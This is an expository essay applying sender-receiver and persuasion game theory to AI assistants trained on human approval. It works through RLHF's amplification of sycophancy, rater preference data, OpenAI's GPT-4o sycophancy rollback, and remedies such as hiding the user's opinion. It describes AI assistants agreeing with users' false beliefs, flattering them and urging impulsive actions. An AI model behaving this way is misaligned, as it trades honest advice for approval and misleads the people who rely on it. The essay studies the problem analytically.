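# Assistants trained on user approval as strategic senders: what persuasion games predict they reveal

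## Senders, receivers and an assistant rewarded for approval

A sender-receiver game is a mathematical model of advice. The sender knows a fact and chooses what to tell the receiver, who does not know it but has to make a decision that depends on it. Economists have studied such games closely since Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed how a better-informed sender communicates with a receiver whose action then determines the welfare of both. If both would choose the same action knowing the fact, the sender has no reason to withhold anything. Most of the theory is about how much the receiver can still learn when the two would choose differently and she has reason to doubt the sender's motives.

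AI assistants fit this description fairly well. A language model may have processed a contract or a private database that its user has not read, and its training objective may differ from hers. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of sales assistants that gain from a purchase and recommender systems that gain from engagement. The assistant considered here has a less obvious objective, which is its readers' approval. Its training reward depends on how people judge a reply, and only indirectly on whether the reply is true.

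### The game, with a running example

Suppose a user is thinking of putting her savings into a café, and she describes the plan to an assistant that can tell better than she can whether it would work. The numbers below come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which a prosecutor tries to get a judge to convict. Here a sound plan corresponds to a guilty defendant, and going ahead corresponds to a conviction.

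1. Chance settles the *state*: the plan is sound with probability 0.3 and unsound with probability 0.7. Both parties know these odds, which form the user's *prior*.
2. The assistant learns the state and sends a *message*. The rule that gives the probability of each message in each state is its *signalling policy*.
3. The user reads the message and revises her belief. The revised belief is her *posterior*.
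4. She takes an *action*: she goes ahead or she stays put.
5. Both collect their *payoffs*. She gets 1 for the right decision (going ahead with a sound plan, or dropping an unsound one) and 0 for the wrong one. The assistant earns approval of 1 if she goes ahead and 0 if she does not, whatever the state.

If the user believes with probability p that the plan is sound, going ahead is right with probability p and staying put is right with probability 1 − p. She therefore goes ahead when p is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the sender prefers. The threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) uses a nearly identical game in which the receiver loses q for acting when she should not and 1 − q for failing to act when she should, so she acts only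 if her belief reaches q. A user who would be ruined by a failed café might have a q of 0.8 or 0.9. The running example keeps 0.5, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

Without advice, the user's belief remains at 0.3, so she stays put. She is right 70% of the time, and the assistant earns no approval. If she learned the state exactly, she would go ahead 30% of the time and never be wrong, and average approval would be 0.3.

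Between those benchmarks, what she learns depends on the signalling policy. Take one chosen only for illustration, under which the assistant praises every sound plan and one unsound plan in five. Bayes' rule then gives the user's belief after praise:

P(sound | praise) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.3 / 0.44 ≈ 0.68

That is enough for her to go ahead. After criticism her belief falls to zero, because under this policy the assistant criticizes only unsound plans. If the assistant had praised every plan, praise would have left her belief at 0.3, however warm or detailed the wording. In these models, a message's meaning depends only on the policy that produced it, not on the dictionary sense of its words.

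The assistant's approval in this example is *state-independent*, meaning it depends only on what the user does. Economists more often study a milder conflict of interest. In the standard version of Sobel and Crawford's model, which Hasani Balyani and colleagues also use, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of her savings that the user ought to invest. The receiver wants her action a to match θ and loses (a − θ)². The sender loses (a − θ − b)², so the action it prefers still depends on the state but is always higher than the receiver's by b, the *bias*.

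### Equilibrium, full revelation and babbling

Nothing so far settles which policy the assistant would follow. For that, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a situation in which each side is already doing the best it can given what the other does. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, part of a graduate course at MIT, sets out the version that applies here, the *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. It consists of a signalling policy, a rule for how the receiver acts on each message, and a belief for her to hold after each message. In every state, the sender uses only messages that earn it the most, given how she will respond. After every message, she takes the action that is best given her belief. And her beliefs follow from the prior and the sender's actual policy by Bayes' rule. (For a message that the policy never produces, Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero, so the definition leaves her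 belief open.)

The condition on beliefs is demanding. In equilibrium, the user knows how often the assistant praises bad plans and discounts its praise by the right amount. She may still lack the fact she needs, but she judges the odds correctly. Real users may know far less about their assistant, and we would need a different analysis for a user who takes praise at face value.

An equilibrium is *fully revealing* if no message appears in two states, so that the receiver always learns the state exactly. It is a *babbling equilibrium* if each message is as likely in one state as in any other, so that she learns nothing and acts on her prior. An assistant that writes pages of fluent commentary on the café is still babbling if it would have written the same pages about any other café. Many equilibria fall between these two.

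A small example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that the same game can have both a fully revealing equilibrium and a babbling one, in which messages carry no information. The world is in state A or B with equal probability, only the sender knows which, and both parties earn 1 if the receiver's action matches the state. If the receiver guesses, each earns 0.5 on average. If the sender uses one symbol for A and another for B, and the receiver acts accordingly, both earn 1 and neither can gain by changing strategy. Babbling is also an equilibrium, because the sender loses nothing by sending noise if the receiver ignores the symbols, and the receiver loses nothing by ignoring them if they are noise. Shared interests therefore make full revelation possible but don't guarantee it.

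When the sender's and receiver's interests differ, full revelation requires that the sender have no reason to pass one state off as another. If the receiver believes every message and acts on it, the sender must, in every state, like the receiver's action at least as much as the action the receiver would take in any other state. Wolitzky writes this as u_S(a_R(θ), θ) ≥ u_S(a_R(θ′), θ) for every pair of states θ and θ′, where u_S is the sender's payoff and a_R(θ) is the receiver's best action when she knows that the state is θ.

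### Cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and commitment

That test assumes that the sender can send any message in any state. Economists call such communication *cheap talk* when sending a message does not itself affect anyone's payoff, the message binds nobody, and the receiver cannot check it. An assistant's statement "This is a strong plan" is cheap talk if the assistant could as easily have written it about a hopeless plan.

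Under *verifiable disclosure* the sender can stay silent but cannot lie. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, describes how this differs from cheap talk using the set M(t) of messages available to a sender who knows t. In cheap talk the set is the same for every t; if M(t) contains only t, the sender has to tell the truth. Disclosure models usually fall between these two cases. In the version that Fréchette and colleagues use, a sender who knows that the state is high can certify this or send a blank message, but cannot certify that the state is low. An assistant comes close to this when it cites the café's lease, since it can leave out a clause but cannot usefully invent one if the user can check the lease herself.

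The remaining possibility is that the sender can *commit* to a signalling policy. In *Bayesian persuasion*, the model that Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced, the sender picks this policy before it learns the state, the receiver sees the policy, and the message then follows it. Their examples include a school that adopts a coarse grading scheme and a clinical trial whose design the researchers must register before they enrol anyone. The assistant's counterpart would be a known and dependable rule for how often it praises each kind of plan.

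Verifiable disclosure changes the equilibrium conditions by limiting which messages the sender can send in each state. Commitment removes the sender's equilibrium condition, because the sender has no choice left to make once it knows the state. Wolitzky notes that this makes more outcomes attainable.

Fréchette and colleagues combine cheap talk, disclosure and Bayesian persuasion in a single game. The sender announces a policy, learns the state, and may then privately revise the policy. The message comes from the announced policy with probability ρ and from the revised one otherwise. At ρ = 0, the game is cheap talk if messages are uncheckable and disclosure if they are checkable. At ρ = 1, it is Bayesian persuasion if messages are uncheckable. Values in between describe a sender whose promises are only partly reliable, as is probably true of most companies. The framework predicts that more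 commitment makes uncheckable messages more informative and checkable ones less so.

Choosing a model for a given case takes judgement. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) notes that economists mainly studied cheap talk for three decades before Bayesian persuasion appeared in 2011, and argues that in many settings it is unreasonable to assume the sender can make credible commitments.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

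The approval in the running example stands for a real training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect human preferences between replies and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. Then the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model towards higher scores.

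Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the procedure a compact form. The reward model assigns a score r(x, y) to reply y to prompt x, and developers fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one reply to the other. Training then maximises the average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The ideal solution is

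π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

where π_base is the starting model, π is the trained one and β measures how hard the training pushes. In words, the trained model writes the same replies as before, in different proportions. Suppose, to invent a case, that the starting model praises an unsound plan in 20% of its replies, and that praise scores one point more than criticism. With β = 1 the trained model praises the plan in about 40% of replies, and with β = 3 in about 83%. A reply that the starting model never produces stays at zero whatever its score.

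Truth affects this formula only through r, so it counts only as far as raters noticed and rewarded it. Explaining why their ratings come to favour agreement requires separate evidence about people. RLHF is also just one part of how companies now train assistants. Lambert lists it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, where the reward does track correctness. The game describes the incentive to win approval, which other parts of training may strengthen or offset.

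### Who sends and who receives

In the mapping from RLHF to the game, the reply is the message, the reward is the sender's payoff, and the state is whatever the user wants to know and the model can work out. In Garrido-Merchán's dictionary between game theory and reinforcement learning, a sender's bias corresponds to the gap between two reward functions, and babbling corresponds to a channel that the listening agent ignores. It is less clear who the players are in the RLHF mapping.

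The sender could be the deployed model, which reads the user's prompt and then replies. Hasani Balyani and colleagues take this view and conclude that cheap talk is the right framework, because a language-model adviser speaks after seeing the relevant input and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders have verified.

Another candidate is the training process. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a sender that learns its messages by trial and error, and also arrives at cheap talk, but for a different reason. A sender gains from commitment only if the receiver responds to changes in the sender's policy. A learning algorithm tests changes one message at a time, and the receiver cannot tell an experiment from the algorithm's usual behavior. The algorithm also adjusts its messages separately for each state, so it ignores how praising bad plans more often makes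 praise worth less to the owners of good ones. Something similar plausibly holds in RLHF, where a rater compares individual replies and never sees how often the model praises good or bad plans.

Of the candidates for sender, the company brings the game closest to Bayesian persuasion, because it chooses the reward and releases a model whose policy is in place before a given user types a question. But Kamenica and Gentzkow's receiver also observes the policy and can rely on it, and it is doubtful that a deployed assistant gives its users anything comparable.

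The receivers are the rater, the reward model and the user. During optimisation the sender interacts only with the reward model, which does not change. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with the same structure, in which a language model learns to persuade through reinforcement learning while the parameters of the receiver, another language model, stay fixed. The receiver is therefore part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating the other player this way is correct while that player is frozen but fails once it learns. A frozen reward model cannot learn to discount praise. Mutual best response can therefore develop only more slowly, if at all, as developers gather new ratings and users get to know the product. Calvano and colleagues assume the opposite extreme, a receiver who always knows the current policy and responds to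 it perfectly.

The running example combines these roles in one person, who both decides about the café and rates the assistant. This is reasonable when ratings come from users, for instance through a thumbs-up button. It is less reasonable for paid raters, who don't bear the consequences of the decision.

### "Strategic" without intentions

The models can treat such an assistant as strategic without assuming that it schemes. In Calvano and colleagues' set-up, the sender is a table of numbers with one entry for each pair of state and message, recording roughly what payoff that message has brought in that state. After each exchange, the algorithm moves the relevant entry towards the payoff it has just received, and it sends messages with higher entries more often. The table contains no model of the receiver and no plan to mislead her, but the sender's policy still shifts towards the messages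 that bring higher payoffs, given how she reacts.

Shapira and colleagues' formula describes the same sort of selection in a language model. They find a similar effect without further training when a developer samples several replies to each prompt and shows only the one that scores highest. This filter has no motives, but the replies it selects tend to win approval for the same reason. The predictions do not depend on whether some models also represent their users' beliefs and try to influence them, which is a separate empirical question.

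The predictions do depend on how far selection goes. At an equilibrium, the sender can't increase its reward by changing its policy, but training may never reach one, or may not stay there. Calvano and colleagues prove that when their sender prefers higher actions than the receiver does, no policy is stable under learning, and in their simulations the messages keep changing indefinitely.

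## Why approval rewards agreement with the user

We assumed the assistant's payoff in the café example, but a real assistant's payoff comes from its training, so we can work out what it rewards by tracing how the ratings shape the trained model. Shapira and colleagues, whose formula for that model appeared in the previous section, do this for one behaviour, agreeing with a user who is wrong.

Sycophancy is measured on prompts that convey a false belief, which the user may state outright or imply in how she frames her question. For a reply y to such a prompt x, A(x, y) is 1 if the reply endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. A policy's sycophancy is the average of A over these prompts. This definition is meant to exclude mistakes the model would make without any hint of what the user thinks.

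### How training amplifies a reward for agreement

The formula weights each reply by e^(βr), and dividing by Z, the average of e^(βr), makes the probabilities add up to one. The average of A after training is therefore E[A · e^(βr)] / Z, where E is the average over the starting model's replies. Subtracting the old average, E[A], gives the first theorem of Shapira and colleagues:

change in A = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

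Training increases agreement if and only if agreement covaries positively with the exponentiated reward across the starting model's replies. The same holds for length, politeness or any other property of a reply.

Because A is either 0 or 1, the covariance takes a simpler form:

change in A = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's replies that agree with the user, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among those replies, and m₀ is the average among the replies that correct her. In the earlier illustration, p was 0.2 and praise scored one point more than criticism. If criticism scores 0 and β = 1, then m₁ = 2.72, m₀ = 1 and Z = 1.34. The change is 0.16 × 1.72 / 1.34, or about 0.20, which raises the share of praise from 20% to 40%, as before.

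The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model nearly always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge hardly drifts. But this protection weakens with stronger training. With the same one-point advantage, a model that starts by agreeing in 1% of its replies ends at about 3% with β = 1 and 17% with β = 3.

When training pushes only lightly, e^(βr) is approximately 1 + βr, and the condition for agreement to grow is simply that agreeing replies earn a higher mean reward than correcting ones. Checking this *mean-gap condition* requires only a set of replies and the reward model's scores for them.

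Comparing mean rewards can give the wrong answer under heavy optimisation, because the exponential weights the highest scores so heavily. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while agreeing replies score 0 except for one in twenty, which is unusually charming and scores 5. The mean reward is 1 for corrections and 0.25 for agreement. Light training (β = 0.1) lowers agreement slightly, from 20% to 19%, but training with β = 1 raises it from 20% to about 43%, almost entirely through the charming replies.

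### How a rater's preference becomes a reward

Optimisation amplifies a reward gap but does not create one, so the gap has to come from the ratings. Developers usually fit the reward model with the *Bradley-Terry* formula, in which the probability that raters prefer reply y to reply y′ is

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Solving the formula for the difference between two scores gives the log-odds that raters prefer one reply to the other. If raters prefer the agreeing reply to the correcting one 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 and the agreeing reply scores higher by ln 1.5, or 0.41. If a model starts out agreeing 20% of the time and all agreeing replies have the same score, this gap raises its agreement rate to 27% at β = 1, 46% at β = 3 and 94% at β = 10. A mild preference for agreement among raters can therefore produce a model that almost always agrees.

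Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one are relevant to this gap. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds over these pairs and prove that the mean reward gap has the same sign as this average if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly. If the formula fits imperfectly, a positive average still implies a positive gap, provided the average is large enough relative to the fitting error.

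The average log-odds of agreement beating a correction can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing replies each beat a correction 60% of the time, and that the tenth is so bad that it loses 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so light training would reduce agreement. Raters who strongly reject the worst flattery can therefore offset a mild preference for agreement in many other cases.

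Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may find an agreeing reply kinder or more supportive even if she does not share the user's belief. Or she may share the user's misconception and mark the answer that matches it as correct. The second reason should matter most when raters judge replies to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophantic models than independent rating does.

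### How often the reward favours agreement

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer but said she was unsure, and in others she challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was certain. They generated 128 replies to each prompt, telling the model to endorse the user's mistake in 64 and correct it in the other 64. They then scored all the replies with publicly available reward models.

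Replies that agreed with the user's wrong answer had a higher mean score than corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar across benchmarks and reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. Corrections therefore scored higher on most prompts, but these questions had settled answers, which makes a correction relatively easy to recognise. A reward model has much less basis for assessing a judgement about someone's business plan.

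The next experiment tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. It sampled N replies to each prompt from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the selected replies agreed with the user more often on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The mean gap therefore predicted the direction of the change in both groups, even though it was measured on replies from a different model. Because a reward model's scores determine both the gap and the selection, this is good evidence for the amplification step but provides little evidence about human raters.

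The model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the model it started from. This can happen even when most prompts favour correction, because the theorem concerns the average change, and a model that already corrects most users has more room to become more sycophantic than less.

Preference data provide weaker evidence than one might expect that people prefer agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies from three large sets of human comparisons, taking into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. For each set, they computed how often people preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often people preferred the less agreeable one. The table gives these margins in percentage points.

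| Preference data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. Much of the preference for agreement appears where the user was right, so rewarding it was reasonable. This undermines the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn to supply it, but a narrower version is still plausible. Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured validation of invalid moral claims, roughly as expected if people judge replies that side with them less strictly, although the three datasets differ in too many ways to confirm this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that a dataset full of valid claims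 could teach a reward model that agreement itself is good, even if every individual rating was sensible.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. For each of 20 values, the researchers then trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed the value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress it. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 values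 chosen at random, emphasizing a value sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was behaving badly and changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

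OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much weight on short-term feedback. The company's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. It said the model had gone beyond flattery by validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

According to the second account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable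 replies.

Under the mean-gap condition, this could happen without any single change looking dangerous. If the total reward is a weighted sum of two signals, the total gap is the same weighted sum of their gaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores corrections one point higher and the thumbs signal scores agreement two points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total gap is 0.4 in favour of correction. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.2 in favour of agreement, and further training makes the model more sycophantic. Thumbs data also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the strongest bias.

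OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI gave this more weight than the testers' doubts. The trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it also measured approval and had the same weakness as the signal it was supposed to check.

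The case fits the theory well but is not a clean test of it. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, still thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because the ways it can go wrong are poorly understood.

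### Advisers judged against the listener's own opinion

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, found the same incentive in ordinary firms. Workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm judges their performance subjectively. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model with a boss who wants to estimate a number, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can estimate it more accurately by working harder, and the boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can judge his report only by how close it comes to her estimate.

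Paying a worker for agreeing with his manager does motivate him to work, since a careful estimate of the truth will usually be close to hers. But it also motivates him to find out what she thinks and shade his report towards it. The pressure to conform is therefore a by-product of the firm's attempt to motivate effort. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to keep its workers honest by giving up incentive pay altogether.

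Economists have disputed whether that trade-off is unavoidable. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that a well-designed contract leads the worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. If they are right, a firm can rely on a supervisor's judgement without making the worker a yes-man, and the problem is how the firm uses her opinion.

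The rater in RLHF is in much the same position as the boss. She often can't learn the right answer, so she compares the reply with what she already believes. Staying honest is harder for the assistant than for the employee, because a user often begins by stating her own estimate, while the employee has to work to discover his boss's.

Prendergast's worker knows that pleasing the boss is different from being right, but the learner in *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cannot tell approval from accuracy. It explains the feedback it receives as well as its limited picture of the world allows, then acts on that explanation. When agreeing brings approval, the learner takes the approval as evidence that it was right, so it has a reason to keep agreeing. Depending on the reward scheme, sycophancy in this model either becomes stable or comes and goes in cycles. The analysis assumes that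 the assistant forms and updates beliefs about its environment, which is a much stronger assumption than Shapira and colleagues need.

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that checking advice against the facts often does not solve the problem. In the model, an expert who does not know his own ability receives a noisy signal about the state of the world and sends a report. An evaluator later observes the state, compares it with the report and revises her opinion of the expert's ability. The expert cares only about that opinion.

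In the simplest version there are two states and two possible signals, and the expert looks better when his report turns out to be right. He therefore reports whichever state he thinks more likely after seeing his signal. If the prior strongly favours one state, a contrary signal is not enough to change his mind, so he reports that state whatever he has seen and the evaluator learns nothing from him. For a signal that is right 80% of the time, truthful reporting is an equilibrium only if the prior probability of each state is between 0.2 and 0.8.

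The result is more severe with continuous signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full revelation is impossible except in special cases, such as when there is no prior information. In their main examples, experts who are expected to tell the truth have an incentive to move their reports towards what everyone already expected, because a surprising report looks like the product of a poor signal. Their earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (1999), found that the most informative equilibrium contains at most two messages, so the expert can convey the direction of his information but not its strength.

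*Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, reports a laboratory experiment that partly supports the theory. People rewarded for seeming well informed reported more truthfully when the state was more uncertain, as the model predicts, but standard theory does not explain all the behaviour observed.

### What happens when the user hides her opinion

The following example takes its signals from Ottaviani and Sørensen and its method of judging from Prendergast. A plan is either sound or unsound. The user has a private hunch that is right 70% of the time, the assistant has a signal that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The assistant calls the plan sound or unsound and earns 1 if its report matches the user's hunch, whether or not the hunch is correct.

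Suppose first that both states are equally likely and that her prompt reveals her hunch. The assistant earns 1 every time by repeating it. She already knew her hunch, so she learns nothing from the report and remains right 70% of the time. If she mistook the echo for an independent opinion, her confidence would rise to 90% without justification.

Now suppose that she keeps the hunch to herself. If the assistant's signal indicates a sound plan, the plan is sound with probability 0.8, and the chance that her hunch also favours it is

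0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

Calling the plan sound therefore earns 0.62 on average, and calling it unsound earns 0.38. These figures swap when the signal is unfavourable, so the assistant reports what it has seen. When the report matches her hunch, her confidence in that answer rises to 90%. When it does not, she should side with the assistant, which is then right 63% of the time. Overall, she now makes the right decision 80% of the time instead of 70%, although the reward still doesn't depend directly on the truth.

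Hiding the rater's hunch works because the assistant then has to predict it, and the best predictor available is the state itself. If the assistant believes the plan is sound with probability p, calling it sound earns 0.3 + 0.4p, and calling it unsound earns 0.3 + 0.4(1 − p). The first is larger whenever p exceeds 0.5. The rater doesn't need to be an expert, since any hunch that is right more than half the time leads the assistant to report the more probable state.

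The more probable state is not always the one that its signal indicates. If 90% of such plans are sound and the assistant's signal is unfavourable, the probability that this one is sound is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Calling the plan sound still brings more approval on average, 0.58 against 0.42, so the assistant calls every plan sound and its report is again uninformative. With a signal that is right 80% of the time, the assistant reports truthfully only for priors between 0.2 and 0.8, the same limits as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's example. The café's prior of 0.3 is within this range.

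The lost warnings matter most to a cautious user. Suppose she invests only if she is at least 90% sure. With a prior of 0.9 and a favourable hunch of her own, she is 95% sure and invests. An honest report of the unfavourable signal would have lowered her confidence to 84%, and she would not have invested.

The example suggests asking before giving one's own view. *Why Yes Men* draws the same lesson for Prendergast's boss, who should conceal her estimate until the last possible moment. Real bosses often make their views plain, and the post suggests this may be because they want to display dominance or because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

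### Tests with language models

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tried something close to this remedy in *Ask Don't Tell*. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters in health, relationships and hobbies, and turned each into matching assertions that varied in firmness and point of view. For example, a user might ask whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, or assert that it is. They gave all 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two of these models graded the replies for agreement, flattery and related faults.

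Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. Among the assertions, scores were lowest for plain statements, higher for beliefs and highest for convictions, and they were also higher when the user wrote in the first person. *SWAY* (2026), which measures sycophancy by varying how much commitment a prompt's wording conveys, found a similar effect of firmer wording in six models.

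Dubois and colleagues then tested ways of dealing with users who had already given their opinion. On their statistical scale, where lower means less sycophantic, the untreated replies scored 1.13. Telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered the score to 0.51. Having it rewrite the user's assertion as a question before answering, within the same conversation, lowered it to 0.16, and having a separate model do the rewriting and pass on only the question lowered it to −0.55. The worked example would lead one to expect this order. Only the last method keeps the opinion from the model that answers.

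The experiment does not show that users learned more. The questions had no clear answers, so no one could check whether the replies became more accurate, and the grades combined agreement with tone. *AI Sycophancy*, by LaMontagne, describes an MIT project that distinguishes answers that move towards the user's belief from flattering wording. In the game, only moving the answer loses information. If an assistant compliments everyone and then gives an accurate verdict, a user who knows its habits can still learn from the verdict.

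An opinion can also be hard to hide. Suppose something in the prompt, such as its tone, lets the assistant guess the user's hunch correctly with probability c. With an even prior, the assistant's own signal predicts her hunch correctly 62% of the time. When the tone and the signal conflict, the assistant earns more approval by following the tone if c exceeds 0.62. A fairly weak clue is therefore enough to make the assistant echo her hunch again, and she again learns nothing.

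Assistants that remember their users have many such clues. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user immediately before her message, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of some other person made little difference. The users' messages already showed their opinions, so the experiment does not measure how well a model can infer a view that the user never expressed. The results suggest that rephrasing the question may not be enough to prevent this agreement if the assistant still has the user's profile.

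Concealing the user's opinion also helps only when approval depends on that opinion. Many people who ask about a plan hope to hear that it is good, whatever they privately think of its chances. If they reward any good news, as the user in the café example does, the assistant gets the most approval by praising every plan, without having to guess their opinions. Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward itself by adding a penalty for agreement.

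## Costless messages: coarse information and babbling

If a user knows that her assistant praises every plan, she will ignore its praise. An assistant whose reward differs only slightly from her interests can still give her some information, even when she can't verify it. How much it can convey depends on the size of that difference and, less obviously, on what she bases her approval on.

### A small bias makes advice coarse

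Take the version of the game in which the state θ is the share of her savings that the user ought to invest. Every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and she loses (a − θ)² if she invests a. Suppose that raters reward accurate advice but also reward encouragement, so that the assistant's payoff is

−(a − θ)² + k·a

For a given θ, this payoff is highest at a = θ + k/2. Completing the square turns it into −(a − θ − b)², with b = k/2, plus terms that the user's action does not affect. The bias b in Crawford and Sobel's model can therefore represent how much raters value encouragement relative to accuracy.

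Any positive bias rules out full revelation here. If the user believed every figure, the assistant would report θ + b instead of θ. If she learned to subtract b, the assistant would do better by adding 2b. Constant exaggeration that the user sees through is therefore not an equilibrium, although Hasani Balyani and colleagues found language models doing roughly this.

The argument works only if the state can vary by small amounts. Wolitzky gives an example in which θ can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 and the bias is 0.1875. When θ is 0, the assistant would like the user to invest 0.1875, and claiming 0.25 gets the user closer to that than the truth does. With a bias of 0.125 or less, the smallest possible lie gets the user no closer to the investment the assistant wants than the truth does, so honesty is an equilibrium. A slightly biased assistant can therefore be fully honest about a question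 with a few well-separated answers, but not about a matter of degree.

With a continuous state, the assistant can still say roughly where θ lies. Suppose two messages lead the user to invest a and a′, with a < a′. The assistant wants her to invest θ + b, so it prefers the message that brings her investment closer to that amount. It sends the message that leads to a′ when θ is high and the other when θ is low, so the states that share a message form an interval. The user knows only the interval and does best to invest its midpoint.

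Call the ends of the intervals t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1. At a boundary tₙ the assistant must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, or it would pay to shift the boundary. Its preferred action, tₙ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

tₙ + b − (tₙ₋₁ + tₙ)/2 = (tₙ + tₙ₊₁)/2 − tₙ − b

Rearranging gives

tₙ₊₁ − tₙ = (tₙ − tₙ₋₁) + 4b

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length ℓ, the N lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Hence

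ℓ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

An equilibrium with N messages exists only if ℓ is positive, which requires 2bN(N − 1) < 1.

With b = 0.04, at most four messages are possible, because 2 × 0.04 × 12 = 0.96 is below 1 and 2 × 0.04 × 20 = 1.6 is above it. From lowest to highest, the intervals have lengths 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49, so the cuts fall at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. The assistant in effect says "almost nothing", "a little", "a fair amount" or "most of it", and the user invests 0.5%, 9.5%, 34.5% or 75.5% of her savings. At the cut of 0.18, the assistant would like her to invest 22%, which is 12.5 percentage points from both 9.5% and 34.5%.

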